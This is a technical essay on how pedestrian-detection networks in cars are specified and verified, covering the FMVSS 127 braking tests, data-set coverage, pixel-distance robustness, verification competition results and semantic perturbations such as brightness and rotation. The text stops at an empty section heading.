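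The threshold defines "imminent" by time to collision, which a sensor can measure. Time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so a car approaching a standing pedestrian at 50 km/h reaches the 4-second threshold at 56 m. At that distance an adult is 32 pixels tall in the example camera's image. The car does not have to start reacting until 20.7 m, about 1.5 s before the collision, so the network has about 2.5 s to correct an early mistake.

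The requirements still don't define "pedestrian" or "resemble". For "resemble", SMIRK relies on an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates how much an input differs from the training data. The detector's setting determines in practice what counts as similar. "Pedestrian" gets its meaning from the images used to train and test the network, and in a simulator somebody has built every figure in those images.

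Borg and colleagues support the requirements with tests because they consider testing much more mature than formal verification for networks of this type. Their safety case follows AMLAS, a process from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. The safety case is large even though SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately minimal. Borg and colleagues consider the evidence sufficient, which is reasonable for the simulated domain, but it supports no claim about people whom the simulator cannot render.

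They report that simulated data particularly limited the value of the negative examples, images of things other than pedestrians. Real streets contain a huge variety of posters, statues and oddly shaped bushes that a simulator's designers never drew, so the evidence for "only if" is weaker than the evidence for "if".

They also found the evaluation of object detectors unintuitive enough that the people on a project need training in it. The network draws a box around each person, and engineers score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the correct box is 30 pixels wide and 90 tall, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,800 of the 3,600 pixels they cover, so the score is 0.5. Whether this counts as finding the pedestrian depends on the minimum score the engineers chose.

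A similar choice determines which network goes into the car. Engineers train several candidates and rank them with a fitness function, a single formula that has to trade off errors such as missed pedestrians and false alarms. Borg and colleagues stress that the whole team has to agree on this trade-off. Part of SMIRK's specification is thus in the fitness function, although the "if and only if" sentence doesn't mention a trade-off.

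### A mannequin instead of a pedestrian

Regulators need a requirement that they can check on any car, whatever technology it uses. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US federal regulation published in the eCFR, covers cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. Its general requirement is that they brake automatically when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. The standard defines neither "pedestrian" nor "imminent". It also requires the car to warn the driver and brake so that it does not hit a mannequin, which anyone with a test track can check.

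| What the mannequin does | Mannequin | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right at 5 km/h and would meet the car a quarter of the way across its front | Adult | 10 to 60 | Day |
| Crosses from the right at 5 km/h and would meet the middle of the car | Adult | 10 to 60 | Day and dark |
| Crosses from the left at 8 km/h and would meet the middle of the car | Adult | 10 to 60 | Day |
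| Comes out from behind two parked cars on the right at 5 km/h and would meet the middle of the car | Child | 10 to 50 | Day |
| Stands in the car's path, facing away | Adult | 10 to 55 | Day and dark |
| Walks ahead of the car, in the same direction, at 5 km/h | Adult | 10 to 65 | Day and dark |

A separate regulation describes the mannequin. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the text, the mannequin simulates an adult or child pedestrian in its appearance and its radar cross section, which is how strongly it reflects radar. The regulation refers to international standards for the details of such targets and for comparing paint colours. This definition ends with a manufactured object, whereas defining "leg" and "torso" always required further definitions.

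Each row of the table has the form of a specification over measured quantities. The precondition limits speed, position and light, and the postcondition is "no collision". The car must pass at any speed in the range, although testers can try only some of them. Because these limits are precise, an engineer can calculate how hard a test is.

In the hidden-child case at 50 km/h, the standard lets the parked cars be as close as 2.2 m to the centre line of the car's path. With the cars there, the child comes into view of a camera on the centre line when about 2.3 m from that line and, moving at 5 km/h, reaches it a little over 1.5 seconds later. The car is about 23 m away when the child comes into view and, on the earlier assumptions, needs 20.7 m to stop, so the system has less than 0.2 s to spare.

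People can also find mistakes in a requirement like this. In 2024 the regulators corrected an error in this scenario, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

The standard treats needless braking in the same way, with two scenes. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel roadworks plate, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. For these two scenes only, this limit puts a number on the word "unintended" in the industry's older safety goal, which Spanfelner and colleagues found impossible to check as it stood.

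A car that brakes for any solid object, without distinguishing a person from a post, could pass all of these tests. The steel plate is only 25 mm thick, the gap between the parked cars is empty, and in the pedestrian tests the mannequin is the only solid thing in the car's path. Conversely, engineers could train a network on pictures of the mannequin until it recognises that object extremely well, and the test results would not show how well it recognises people.

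The test conditions leave out a lot of ordinary driving. The track must be dry and almost level, with no rain or fog. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and darkness tests at most 0.2 lux. A city street under street lamps typically has between a few lux and a few tens of lux, so neither test covers it. None of the mannequins uses a wheelchair, pushes a bicycle or lies on the ground. The general duty to brake for pedestrians may well cover people in these situations, but it applies only under the same test conditions, and the standard has no test for braking for them.

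Carmakers do not have to comply with the standard yet, and most have until 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the proposal is open for public comment, so the 2029 date still holds for now. NHTSA cites preliminary tests of 2025 models, which showed that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light.

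The carmakers' association also challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The case was still pending in November 2026, according to a Reuters report that Boursorama published in French as *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The association argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically. The two sides can disagree productively about speeds, deadlines and false braking because the test leaves little doubt about what the car must do.

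### Data sets as requirements

A large collection of labelled images comes closer to representing the variety of real pedestrians than a few mannequins do. Salay and Czarnecki's adapted version of ISO 26262 requires engineers to write down what such a collection must contain, alongside the partial specification, and then to check the collected images against these requirements. The images must cover the whole range of inputs and include more of those in which an error would be most dangerous.

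One way to define coverage comes from ordinary software testing, in which engineers divide the inputs into groups that should produce similar behaviour. For pedestrians, an engineer might choose three levels of light, three postures, three ranges of distance and three degrees of concealment. This gives 81 combinations, or 8,100 images at 100 per combination. Ten such characteristics would give 59,049 combinations, some of which hardly ever occur in traffic. Choosing the characteristics also partly defines "pedestrian". If "seated" is not among the postures, wheelchair users may be missing from the data without anyone noticing.

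Good results on such data support a statistical statement. If a network finds the pedestrian in all of 1,000 test images from one group, its true miss rate in that group is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the images are independent random samples of what cars encounter in that group. A thousand consecutive frames of one woman crossing one street would provide enough images but almost no evidence about how well the network detects anyone else. Salay and Czarnecki point out that nobody can guarantee that a data set is representative, and that road conditions may change after engineers collect it.

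Current road-vehicle standards regulate this process but do not settle the content. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working detector failing to recognise someone. Developers following it test the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably small. Borg and colleagues observe that standards of this type prescribe the contents of a safety case at a high level, and that each organisation decides how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 specifically for AI in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements for data sets as well as for the trained component. A company that follows both standards still has to decide which people its images should show.

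### Answers that must not change

A labelled data set gives the right answer for each image in it and for no other. Salay and Czarnecki have a way to extend these answers: engineers specify changes to an image that should leave the answer the same. They call such a change g an invariant of the classifier F and define it by

for all images I, F(g(I)) = F(I).

Engineers can require a network that detects a pedestrian in an image to also detect one when snow is added to that image. This requirement contains no definition of "pedestrian", and a program can check it by comparing the two outputs, without needing the correct answer. Engineers can also use the requirement to produce training data, by adding artificial snow to labelled photographs and keeping the labels.

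Some outputs should change when the image changes. If a pedestrian moves 10 pixels to the right in the image, a network that draws boxes should move its box 10 pixels to the right too. Salay and Czarnecki write this more general requirement as F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)), where g′ is the matching change in the output, and call the pair an equivariant. The braking decision needs more care, because the same shift can move a person from the kerb onto the road, and the output should then change from "continue" to "brake".

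Taken literally, "for all images" is too strong. One of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is a function that shifts an image one pixel to the right, which should not change whether it shows a pedestrian. Suppose the function fills the empty column on the left with black. Because the formula applies to every image, including already shifted ones, the classification must also stay the same after two shifts, three shifts and so on. An image 1,920 pixels wide is entirely black after 1,920 shifts, so a classifier that satisfies the formula must give every image the same answer as a black one.

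Snow causes the same problem, because enough of it hides any pedestrian. The requirement makes sense only until the image has changed so much that the pedestrian is no longer recognisable, at which point the answer should change.

Human judgement is one way to set that limit. Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that a change to an image which does not affect people's decisions about it should not affect the network's either. They measured how well about 2,000 people recognised images under eight kinds of change, and used the results to set limits that a program can check. People's judgements thus take the place of a written definition. But the limits depend on the images and participants in the experiment, and a human standard is low on a dark road, where drivers also overlook people. One version of the requirement demands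 only that the network's answers stay the same, so a network that misses a woman in a dark coat on a clear day can meet it by missing her in the snow as well.

Proving an invariant, rather than testing it on samples, requires an exact description of the full set of changed images. Realistic snow is hard to describe this way, but small changes in brightness are easy, because a single number can limit how far each pixel may differ from its value in the labelled photograph.

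## Distance from a labelled image as the specification

Limiting how far each pixel may differ from a labelled photograph leads to local robustness, the property that most research on verifying image networks studies. A person labels one image, x0, and the property requires the network to give the same answer for every image close to it:

for all x, if ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x0).

Here ‖x − x0‖ is the distance between the two images, and ε (epsilon) is a limit an engineer chooses. For the braking rule, x0 could be a photograph of a woman in a dark coat 30 m ahead, which a person has labelled "brake". The engineer first checks that the network answers "brake" for x0, because a network that answers "continue" could satisfy the formula by making the same mistake for every nearby image. A proof then covers all images within ε of x0, and nobody needs to define a woman, a coat or a road.

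### Three distances and a proof on four pixels

Suppose an image is grey and each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Cameras usually record 256 levels, so one level is 1/255. Researchers mostly use three distances:

- L∞ is the largest change in any single pixel.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all.

If four pixels change by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.3, the L∞ distance is 0.3, the L2 distance is about 0.33 and the L0 distance is 3. An L∞ limit allows small changes to every pixel, an L0 limit allows any change to a few pixels, and an L2 limit allows either many small changes or a few large ones.

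A toy network shows what a proof looks like. It has four inputs and computes one score,

x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 − 0.6,

and it answers "pedestrian" when the score is positive. The labelled image is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), which has a score of 0.8. Under an L∞ limit, the worst an opponent can do is to darken the first two pixels by ε and lighten the last two by ε. Each of these changes lowers the score by ε, so the lowest score in the whole box is 0.8 − 4ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.2, which proves the property for infinitely many images at once. At ε = 0.2 the image (0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4) has a score of exactly 0, so no better proof exists.

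Whether the property holds depends on how distance is measured. An L2 change of size ε can lower this score by at most 2ε, because the weight vector (1, 1, −1, −1) has length 2. The score starts at 0.8, so the property holds for every ε below 0.4. Under L0, the property fails when a single pixel changes, because turning the first pixel from 0.9 to 0 lowers the score to −0.1.

In a larger image, tiny changes add up. With a million pixels and weights of ±0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 100. This is one reason networks have adversarial examples, which are images that look unchanged to a person but receive a different answer. The original purpose of local robustness was to find such images, or to prove that none exist near a given image.

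### Why researchers settled on it

Local robustness needs a label, a distance measure and a limit ε on that distance, all of which are available for any image and also for sound. For a three-second recording of a siren, ε would limit how far each of the 48,000 pressure values may change. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) argue in *The CAISAR Platform* that writing down what a network should compute from images or text is often impractical, if not impossible, whereas local robustness remains well defined.

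A verifier built for ACAS Xu properties can also attempt the L∞ version, because the images within ε of the labelled image form a box, as the inputs of an ACAS Xu property do.

Engineers usually write such properties in VNN-LIB, the file format that the annual verification competition adopted in its second year. A VNN-LIB file states the conditions that a counterexample must meet. For the photograph of the woman, these would be upper and lower limits for every pixel value and the condition that "continue" scores at least as high as "brake". A network with 150,528 inputs needs 301,056 inequalities for the limits alone. Alberti and colleagues object that people can hardly write or maintain such files. In practice, a short program generates them from the photograph and ε, and ε is the only number that an expert could dispute.

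According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB also could not express a property that applies the same network twice or involves several networks. Some teams got around this kind of limit by building part of the property into the network. One group wanted to compare the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller with a formula in its inputs, so it added a connection that copied the inputs into the output, where the format could refer to them. Matthew Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. The new version allows several networks and non-linear operations, and in 2026 every problem set in the competition's main track came with a 2.0 version. Engineers can now write much richer conditions, but the inputs in those conditions are still pixels.

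A less obvious mistake is to state the allowed change in the wrong units. Software usually rescales an image before the network receives it, and the VNN-LIB file does not record this step. Suppose the software divides every pixel value by 0.25. A change of 8/255 in the photograph then becomes 32/255 at the network's input. If an engineer who wants to allow 8/255 in the photograph writes 8/255 in the file, the verifier may return a valid proof, but it covers changes of only up to 2/255 in the photograph. Alberti and colleagues call such a mismatch between the intended property and the verified one an embedding gap. Their platform, CAISAR, lets users state the rescaling as part of the property.

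### What size of network verifiers can handle

The largest network in the recent competitions is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems set for it, some of which let a single pixel vary and others all 150,528 input values. With one free pixel, the box of allowed inputs has very few dimensions however large the network is, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much a proof covers.

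Most of the image problems use much smaller networks. Two classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in 100 classes, have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The competition also includes two small transformers, the design behind many current vision systems. They have about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly. The problems for them allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255.

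Ladner and colleagues give the results for 2026. The table shows what the best tool, α,β-CROWN, achieved on three sets of robustness problems.

| Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 on simple networks for digits, house numbers and small photographs | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| 200 on CIFAR-100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| 60 on networks trained to be provably robust, 36 of them chosen because they are slow to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |

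The tool settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems within the limit of 100 seconds per problem. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these problems and left out the images that a simple bound calculation settles, so the share would be higher for randomly chosen images.

Training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list the best results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. For ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 66.0%. For ε = 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.5%. A car's pedestrian detector with these figures would be useless, although CIFAR-10 has different classes and tiny pictures.

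One problem set is closer to a car's task. It uses a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used object detector that draws boxes around the things it finds. The property requires that, for every small change to the image, the detector still outputs at least one box for the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. The images measure 52 by 52, and the example camera records about 770 times as many pixels.

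Verifiers will probably keep improving quickly. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with an AI coding tool, and it finished within 3% of the winner's score. Better verifiers will prove local robustness for larger networks and larger ε, but what that property means for a pedestrian depends on how distance from the labelled image is measured.

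### Erasing a pedestrian is a small change

The example camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and produces images of 1920 by 1080, or 2,073,600 pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide who stands 60 m away is about 28 pixels tall and 8 wide, and fills about 236 pixels. Someone paints over the pedestrian with the colour of the road, which changes each of these pixels by 0.5.

Two harmless changes provide a comparison. The first lightens the whole image by 0.02, about five grey levels, which few people would notice. The second turns the camera by 0.06 degrees, which shifts the image sideways by one pixel. For the shift, we assume that 10,000 pixels lie on sharp edges, where the value jumps by 0.5, and that the rest of the image is smooth.

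| Change | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian painted out | 0.5 | 7.7 | 236 |
| Whole image lighter by 0.02 | 0.02 | 28.8 | 2,073,600 |
| Image shifted by one pixel | 0.5 | 50 | 10,000 |

The two harmless changes are much further from the original in L2 distance than the erasure is. For the network to tolerate the lighter image, ε must be at least 28.8, and images with 14 pedestrians of this size painted out also fall within that distance. The ranking under L0 is just as bad.

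L∞ does better because it rates the lighter image as a much smaller change than the erasure. This is a good reason for its popularity, apart from the convenience of boxes. But it rates a one-pixel shift at a sharp edge as just as large a change as the loss of the pedestrian. If ε is below 0.5, the property does not cover the shifted image, and if ε is 0.5 or more, it also covers the image without the pedestrian. Rotation and changes of weather cause the same problem, because they move edges or alter many pixels by a large amount.

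### Proofs that miss the next image

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a network's real input the boxes cover. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which are far simpler than street scenes. They call the usual approach "data as specification" because it specifies answers only in the neighbourhoods of labelled examples.

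Geng and colleagues give the example of a test image of a 1 whose closest training image is 0.5294 away in L∞. The network classifies another image, only 0.2 away from that training image, as an 8, so a provable box around the training image must have a radius below 0.2 and cannot reach the test image. The largest ε in the 2021 competition was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit in the collection differ by more than that. Geng and colleagues conclude that neighbourhoods of the training images cover 0% of the test images.

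The same problem arises between consecutive video frames. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car travels 46 cm from one frame to the next, and a road marking 10 m ahead moves about 7 pixels in the image. Even if an engineer proved robustness around the first frame, the second would almost certainly lie outside the box. A million such proofs would still leave almost every image the car will record without a specified answer.

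Geng and colleagues replace the box with a condition inside the network. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and images of the same digit tend to produce similar combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. An activation pattern requires some ReLUs to be active and some to be inactive, and leaves the others free. To build the pattern for a digit, they run all the training images of that digit through the network. The pattern requires a ReLU to be active if it was active for at least a share δ of the images, and inactive if it was inactive for at least that share.

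A verifier can then check whether any array of pixels that follows the pattern for 1, however far from the training images, gets another answer. For δ = 0.99, it proved that none does. The choice of δ determines how many real images the pattern covers, as the counts for the 1,135 test images of a 1 show.

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
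|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

A lower δ puts more ReLUs on the lists, which makes the pattern stricter, so fewer images follow it. The loosest pattern covers nearly every image of a 1, but it also admits other digits, and the verifier found counterexamples when it combined this pattern with a box of ε = 0.2.

A single proof that covers 84% of unseen images of a digit is a large improvement on 0%, and Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a reasonable definition of the digit 1 that a machine can check. But the definition is in terms of the network's own activations. The proof shows that the network outputs "1" whenever its ReLUs are in a certain state, but not that every image producing this state shows a 1. Geng and colleagues mention that the inputs include "garbage images", which resemble nothing.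 For pedestrians, the danger lies in the images that the pattern leaves out. If a network barely reacts to wheelchair users, images of them will not follow its pattern for "pedestrian", and the proof will not apply to them.

The results were also weaker for photographs. On CIFAR-10 no pattern with δ = 1 existed. Geng and colleagues took seven images known to have counterexamples and combined patterns with boxes. With δ = 0.9 they could prove the property for three of the seven at ε = 0.12, ten times the usual limit, but the property ruled out confusion with only one of the nine other classes.

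### When the counterexample is right

Local robustness counts any nearby image that the network labels differently as an error, even though the perturbation may have changed what the image shows. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues looked for such cases among the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN produced. In one, the original image is a 0, but the counterexample looks like a 6, and the network labels it 6.

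They first used other networks, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, to assess the labels, and accepted a label if about 30% of these networks predicted it. Then they checked the results by eye for one network from each collection, with ε = 0.03. By their counts, the network's new label was defensible in 79 of 695 counterexamples on MNIST (11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%) and in 35 of 615 on CIFAR-10 (5.7%). In a further experiment, they allowed the network to give any label that the group of networks had accepted for the original image, which cut the share on MNIST to 3.2%.

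The remaining 88.6% of counterexamples on MNIST, found at a small ε, were genuine errors by the network. The share of false counterexamples should grow with ε, because a larger box contains more images that show something other than the labelled object.

The opposite failure, in which a network ignores a change that matters, is more dangerous because the network can be certified as robust and still fail this way. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) distinguishes excessive sensitivity, where the answer changes although the meaning does not, from excessive insensitivity, where the meaning changes but the answer does not. Local robustness forbids only excessive sensitivity, and may encourage excessive insensitivity. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained for robustness within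 a distance were more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to changes in meaning that leave the answer the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends this to MNIST networks with certified robustness. The attack altered digits within the certified distance until a group of people saw a different digit, but the networks kept their original answers, as their certificates guaranteed.

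The same can happen on a road. On an unlit street at night, the pixels of a person in a dark coat might differ from the asphalt behind them by at most 0.03. An engineer labels a photograph of the empty street "continue" and proves local robustness for ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The image with the person in it is within ε of that photograph, so the proof guarantees that the car will drive on.

If somebody also labels the image with the person "brake" and requires robustness there, the specification contradicts itself and no network can satisfy it. To avoid this, ε must be less than half the distance between the two images, since otherwise some image lies in both boxes and needs both answers. In this scene, that means less than 0.015, or just under four grey levels. In daylight, with a difference of 0.5, ε could be nearly 0.25. A safe ε depends on how faintly a pedestrian can appear in the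 scene, which an engineer cannot work out without knowing what pedestrians look like. The property avoids a definition of "pedestrian" only if ε is small enough that nobody doubts the label.

### What a small ε is good for

A good network must be locally robust for a sufficiently small ε. If a network brakes for a photograph but not for the same photograph with some pixels two levels lighter, it is wrong about one of them under any definition of "pedestrian". Failing this condition rules a network out, but meeting it does not show that the network detects people.

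This specification is useful against tampering. An attacker who can alter the camera's data before it reaches the network may prefer changes that nobody would notice in a recording, and a proof shows that no such change up to ε will make the network mislabel the image. The proof does not cover a patch on a jacket or a sticker on a lens, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

The other natural use is for sensor noise, where an engineer can derive ε from the camera. Suppose each of the 6.2 million colour values in an image varies independently around its true value, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one level. About four values per image will be off by more than five levels. With ε = 6/255, the box contains about 99 in 100 of the noisy images, but with ε = 2/255 it contains practically none, because nearly 5% of the values in each image fall outside the limits.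 Proofs for ε = 2/255 would therefore not cover this fairly ordinary noise. The worst case inside a larger box is also far more harmful than typical noise, which hardly ever pushes every pixel in the most harmful direction, so engineers who care only about noise may prefer a statistical test.

### Global and confidence-aware versions

Newer variants keep the pixel distance but change the behaviour required within it or the images the requirement covers. Global robustness drops the labelled image. In its simplest form, it requires the network to give the same answer for any two images within a distance δ of each other. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that this forces the network to give one answer for all inputs. With δ = 2/255 in L∞, for example, 128 steps are enough to turn any image into any other, and the answer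 must stay the same at every step.

They describe two repairs from earlier work. One lets the network's scores differ by a limited amount between neighbouring images, so the answer can change gradually. The other adds the answer "not robust here" and requires two neighbouring images to get the same answer unless the network gives this one for at least one of them. A car could treat "not robust here" as a reason to slow down. This version also tolerates erratic behaviour on images of noise, as long as the network marks them "not robust here".

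Boetius and Leue show how an ordinary verifier can check such properties. They join two copies of the network and add a small hand-built network that generates pairs of neighbouring images and another that compares the copies' outputs. The verifier then checks one larger network with a simple condition on its output. For the example camera, this larger network would have about 12 million inputs. The guarantee would cover every image, including the next video frame. But the property contains no labels, so a network that never brakes satisfies it.

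Confidence-aware versions keep the labelled image and take account of how sure the network is. A classifier usually turns its scores into percentages that add up to 100, and the percentage of the winning answer is its confidence. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, define three variants:

- Relaxed robustness ignores a wrong answer if the network's confidence in it is below a threshold. In one example, a picture of a horse turned into "deer" with a confidence of only 24%.
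- Strong robustness also limits how far the confidence in the right answer may fall. One network stayed with "ship" under a change of up to 16/255, but its confidence dropped from 96% to 22%.
- Smoothness limits any change in confidence, up or down. The confidence in "truck" for one picture ranged from under 4% to nearly 97% within the same distance.

Calculating exact confidence percentages involves exponentials, which most verifiers handle badly, so the method instead requires a minimum gap between the highest score and every other score. For a threshold of 80%, the gap is −ln(100/80 − 1), or about 1.39. If the verifier proves that no wrong answer leads by this much, no wrong answer has a confidence above 80%. With more than two classes, however, a counterexample that meets the gap may have a confidence below 80%, and with ten classes it may be as low as 31%. With only "brake" and "continue",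 the gap and the percentage correspond exactly.

A network that answers "continue" with 70% confidence when a person is on the road would pass the relaxed property with a threshold of 80%. That is acceptable only if the car brakes whenever confidence is low, which the engineer would have to specify and check separately. Strong robustness is the safer requirement for the braking rule, because a network fails it if its confidence in "brake" drops too far, even if the answer stays the same.

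The same framework covers affinity robustness, in which the engineer lists classes that the network may confuse with one another. For the person pushing a bicycle, the engineer could allow small changes to the image to switch the network's output from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", since the car should brake for both, but not to "road".

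## Image changes that carry meaning

Two of the pixel distances, L2 and L0, rate a slightly lighter picture as a bigger change than a picture with the pedestrian painted out. An engineer who wants the network to tolerate lighter pictures can avoid this by naming the change instead of measuring it. The labelled photograph x0 stays, and a function T that alters it in a known way replaces the distance:

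for all θ in Θ, f(T(x0, θ)) = f(x0).

Here θ stands for one or more named parameters, such as added brightness or rotation angle, and Θ is the range the engineer allows. The perturbation set contains only the images that T can produce. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, define safety for a single image in this form and allow any checkable condition on the output. For instance, a car's steering angle must stay within a tolerance t of its value for the original image. For the braking rule, the condition could be that deceleration never falls more than 0.5 m/s² below its value for the original image.

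The ranges are also easier to dispute than ε, because a camera engineer can measure how far a mounting tilts on a rough road and object to a limit of 2 degrees.

### Brightness and contrast

The usual formula replaces every pixel value ξ with αξ + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Since x0 is a fixed photograph, its pixel values are constants, so the formula is linear in α and β. An engineer can therefore write it as an extra layer in front of the network. For a pixel with the value 0.9, this layer computes 0.9α + β. The enlarged network has two inputs, so the verifier searches a box with two dimensions instead of two million.

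The toy network from the pixel-distance example shows the benefit of the extra layer. The network outputs "pedestrian" when the score x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 − 0.6 is positive. For the image (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), adding the layer makes the score 1.4α − 0.6, because β cancels out. If α lies between 0.8 and 1.1 and β between −0.05 and 0, the score is at least 0.52, which proves the property. These ranges let the first pixel fall by 0.23, from 0.9 to 0.67, although the L∞ property already fails at 0.2. It fails because the L∞ box includes an image whose first two pixels are 0.2 darker and last two are 0.2 lighter. No α and β in these ranges darken the first two pixels while lightening the last two.

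A camera cannot record values below 0 or above 1, so the formula needs a cut-off. Without one, α = 0.5 and β = −0.3 make the last two pixels negative and the score is 0.1, still "pedestrian". A camera would record 0 for both pixels, giving a score of −0.35. The expression ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) reproduces the cut-off exactly but requires about four million extra ReLUs for the example camera.

The safe range for α depends on the photograph, as the safe ε did. If α is close to 0, every image turns a uniform grey. At night, the pixels of the woman in the dark coat differ from the asphalt by 0.03. At α = 0.1 the difference shrinks to 0.003, which is less than one grey level, so she disappears from the recorded image.

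Haze fits the same scheme. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) mixes the image x with a uniform haze colour C, giving (1 − h)x + hC, where h is the amount of haze. This formula reduces contrast equally at every distance, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Fog that removes half the contrast of a pedestrian 60 m away removes only about 11% at 10 m. A better formula needs the distance at every pixel, which a photograph does not contain.

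### Rotation

Rotation has a single parameter, the angle, but is much harder to describe exactly. To fill a pixel of the rotated image, the software finds the point in the original that the pixel came from. This point usually lies between four pixel centres, so the software averages their values, giving the nearest one the most weight. As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc, which changes the weights and takes the point into new groups of four pixels. At the left edge of the example image, 960 pixels from the centre, one degree of rotation moves the point by about 17 pixels. Over that distance the pixel's value can rise and fall several times, and no linear layer can reproduce such a curve.

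One solution is to enclose the curve in a simpler shape that a verifier can handle. Suppose a thin bright line passes over a pixel as the angle goes from 0 to 1 degree, and the pixel's value climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 and falls back to 0.2. The crudest enclosure allows any value between 0.2 and 0.8 at every angle. A better method uses one straight line below the curve and one above it, but for this symmetrical peak the best two lines are flat and give the same enclosure. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side. Two upper lines, one rising and one falling, follow this peak exactly and halve the enclosed area.

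Their program fits the lines to a sample of angles. It then calculates how far the curve could go past the lines between those angles and moves the lines outwards by that amount, so the enclosure is guaranteed to contain every rotated image. The enclosure also contains images that no rotation produces, so a verifier may fail to prove a true property.

On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, Batten and colleagues proved robustness to rotations of 10 degrees for 48% of 50 test images, compared with 20% when they used single lines. Dividing the rotation into smaller steps helps more. With a 30-degree rotation split into ten steps of 3 degrees, they certified 92.9% of the digits for a network that classifies 99.1% correctly. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, they certified 66.0% against a combined rotation of 2 degrees and shear of 2%, for a network with 68.5% accuracy.

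These methods are getting faster. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier that runs on graphics processors and is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than its predecessors. They used it during training and were the first to verify this kind of robustness for an autonomous-driving network. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, report that engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have since improved on the precision and speed of earlier tools.

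The other solution is to test every possible rotated image. Infinitely many angles produce only finitely many images, because software rounds positions and pixel values. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels and angles from −2 to 2 degrees, Pei and colleagues need to test at most 95,496 angles. They run the network on each image without needing its weights, so the method also works on commercial image-recognition services. Across twelve kinds of property and fifteen vision systems, they verified 31.7% of the test images on average.

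The proof covers rotation as the software performs it. A tilted camera also records scenery outside the original frame, but the software has no image data for the corners and must fill them in.

Scaling an image can change which label is correct. Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian 70 m away and its label is "continue". Enlarged by a factor of 1.3, she looks as tall as someone 54 m away. At 50 km/h, that distance is inside the 4-second threshold that SMIRK uses, yet the property still requires "continue". Because the scale factor is an explicit parameter, the engineer can calculate that it must stay below 1.25 here.

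### Blur, filters and time-warping

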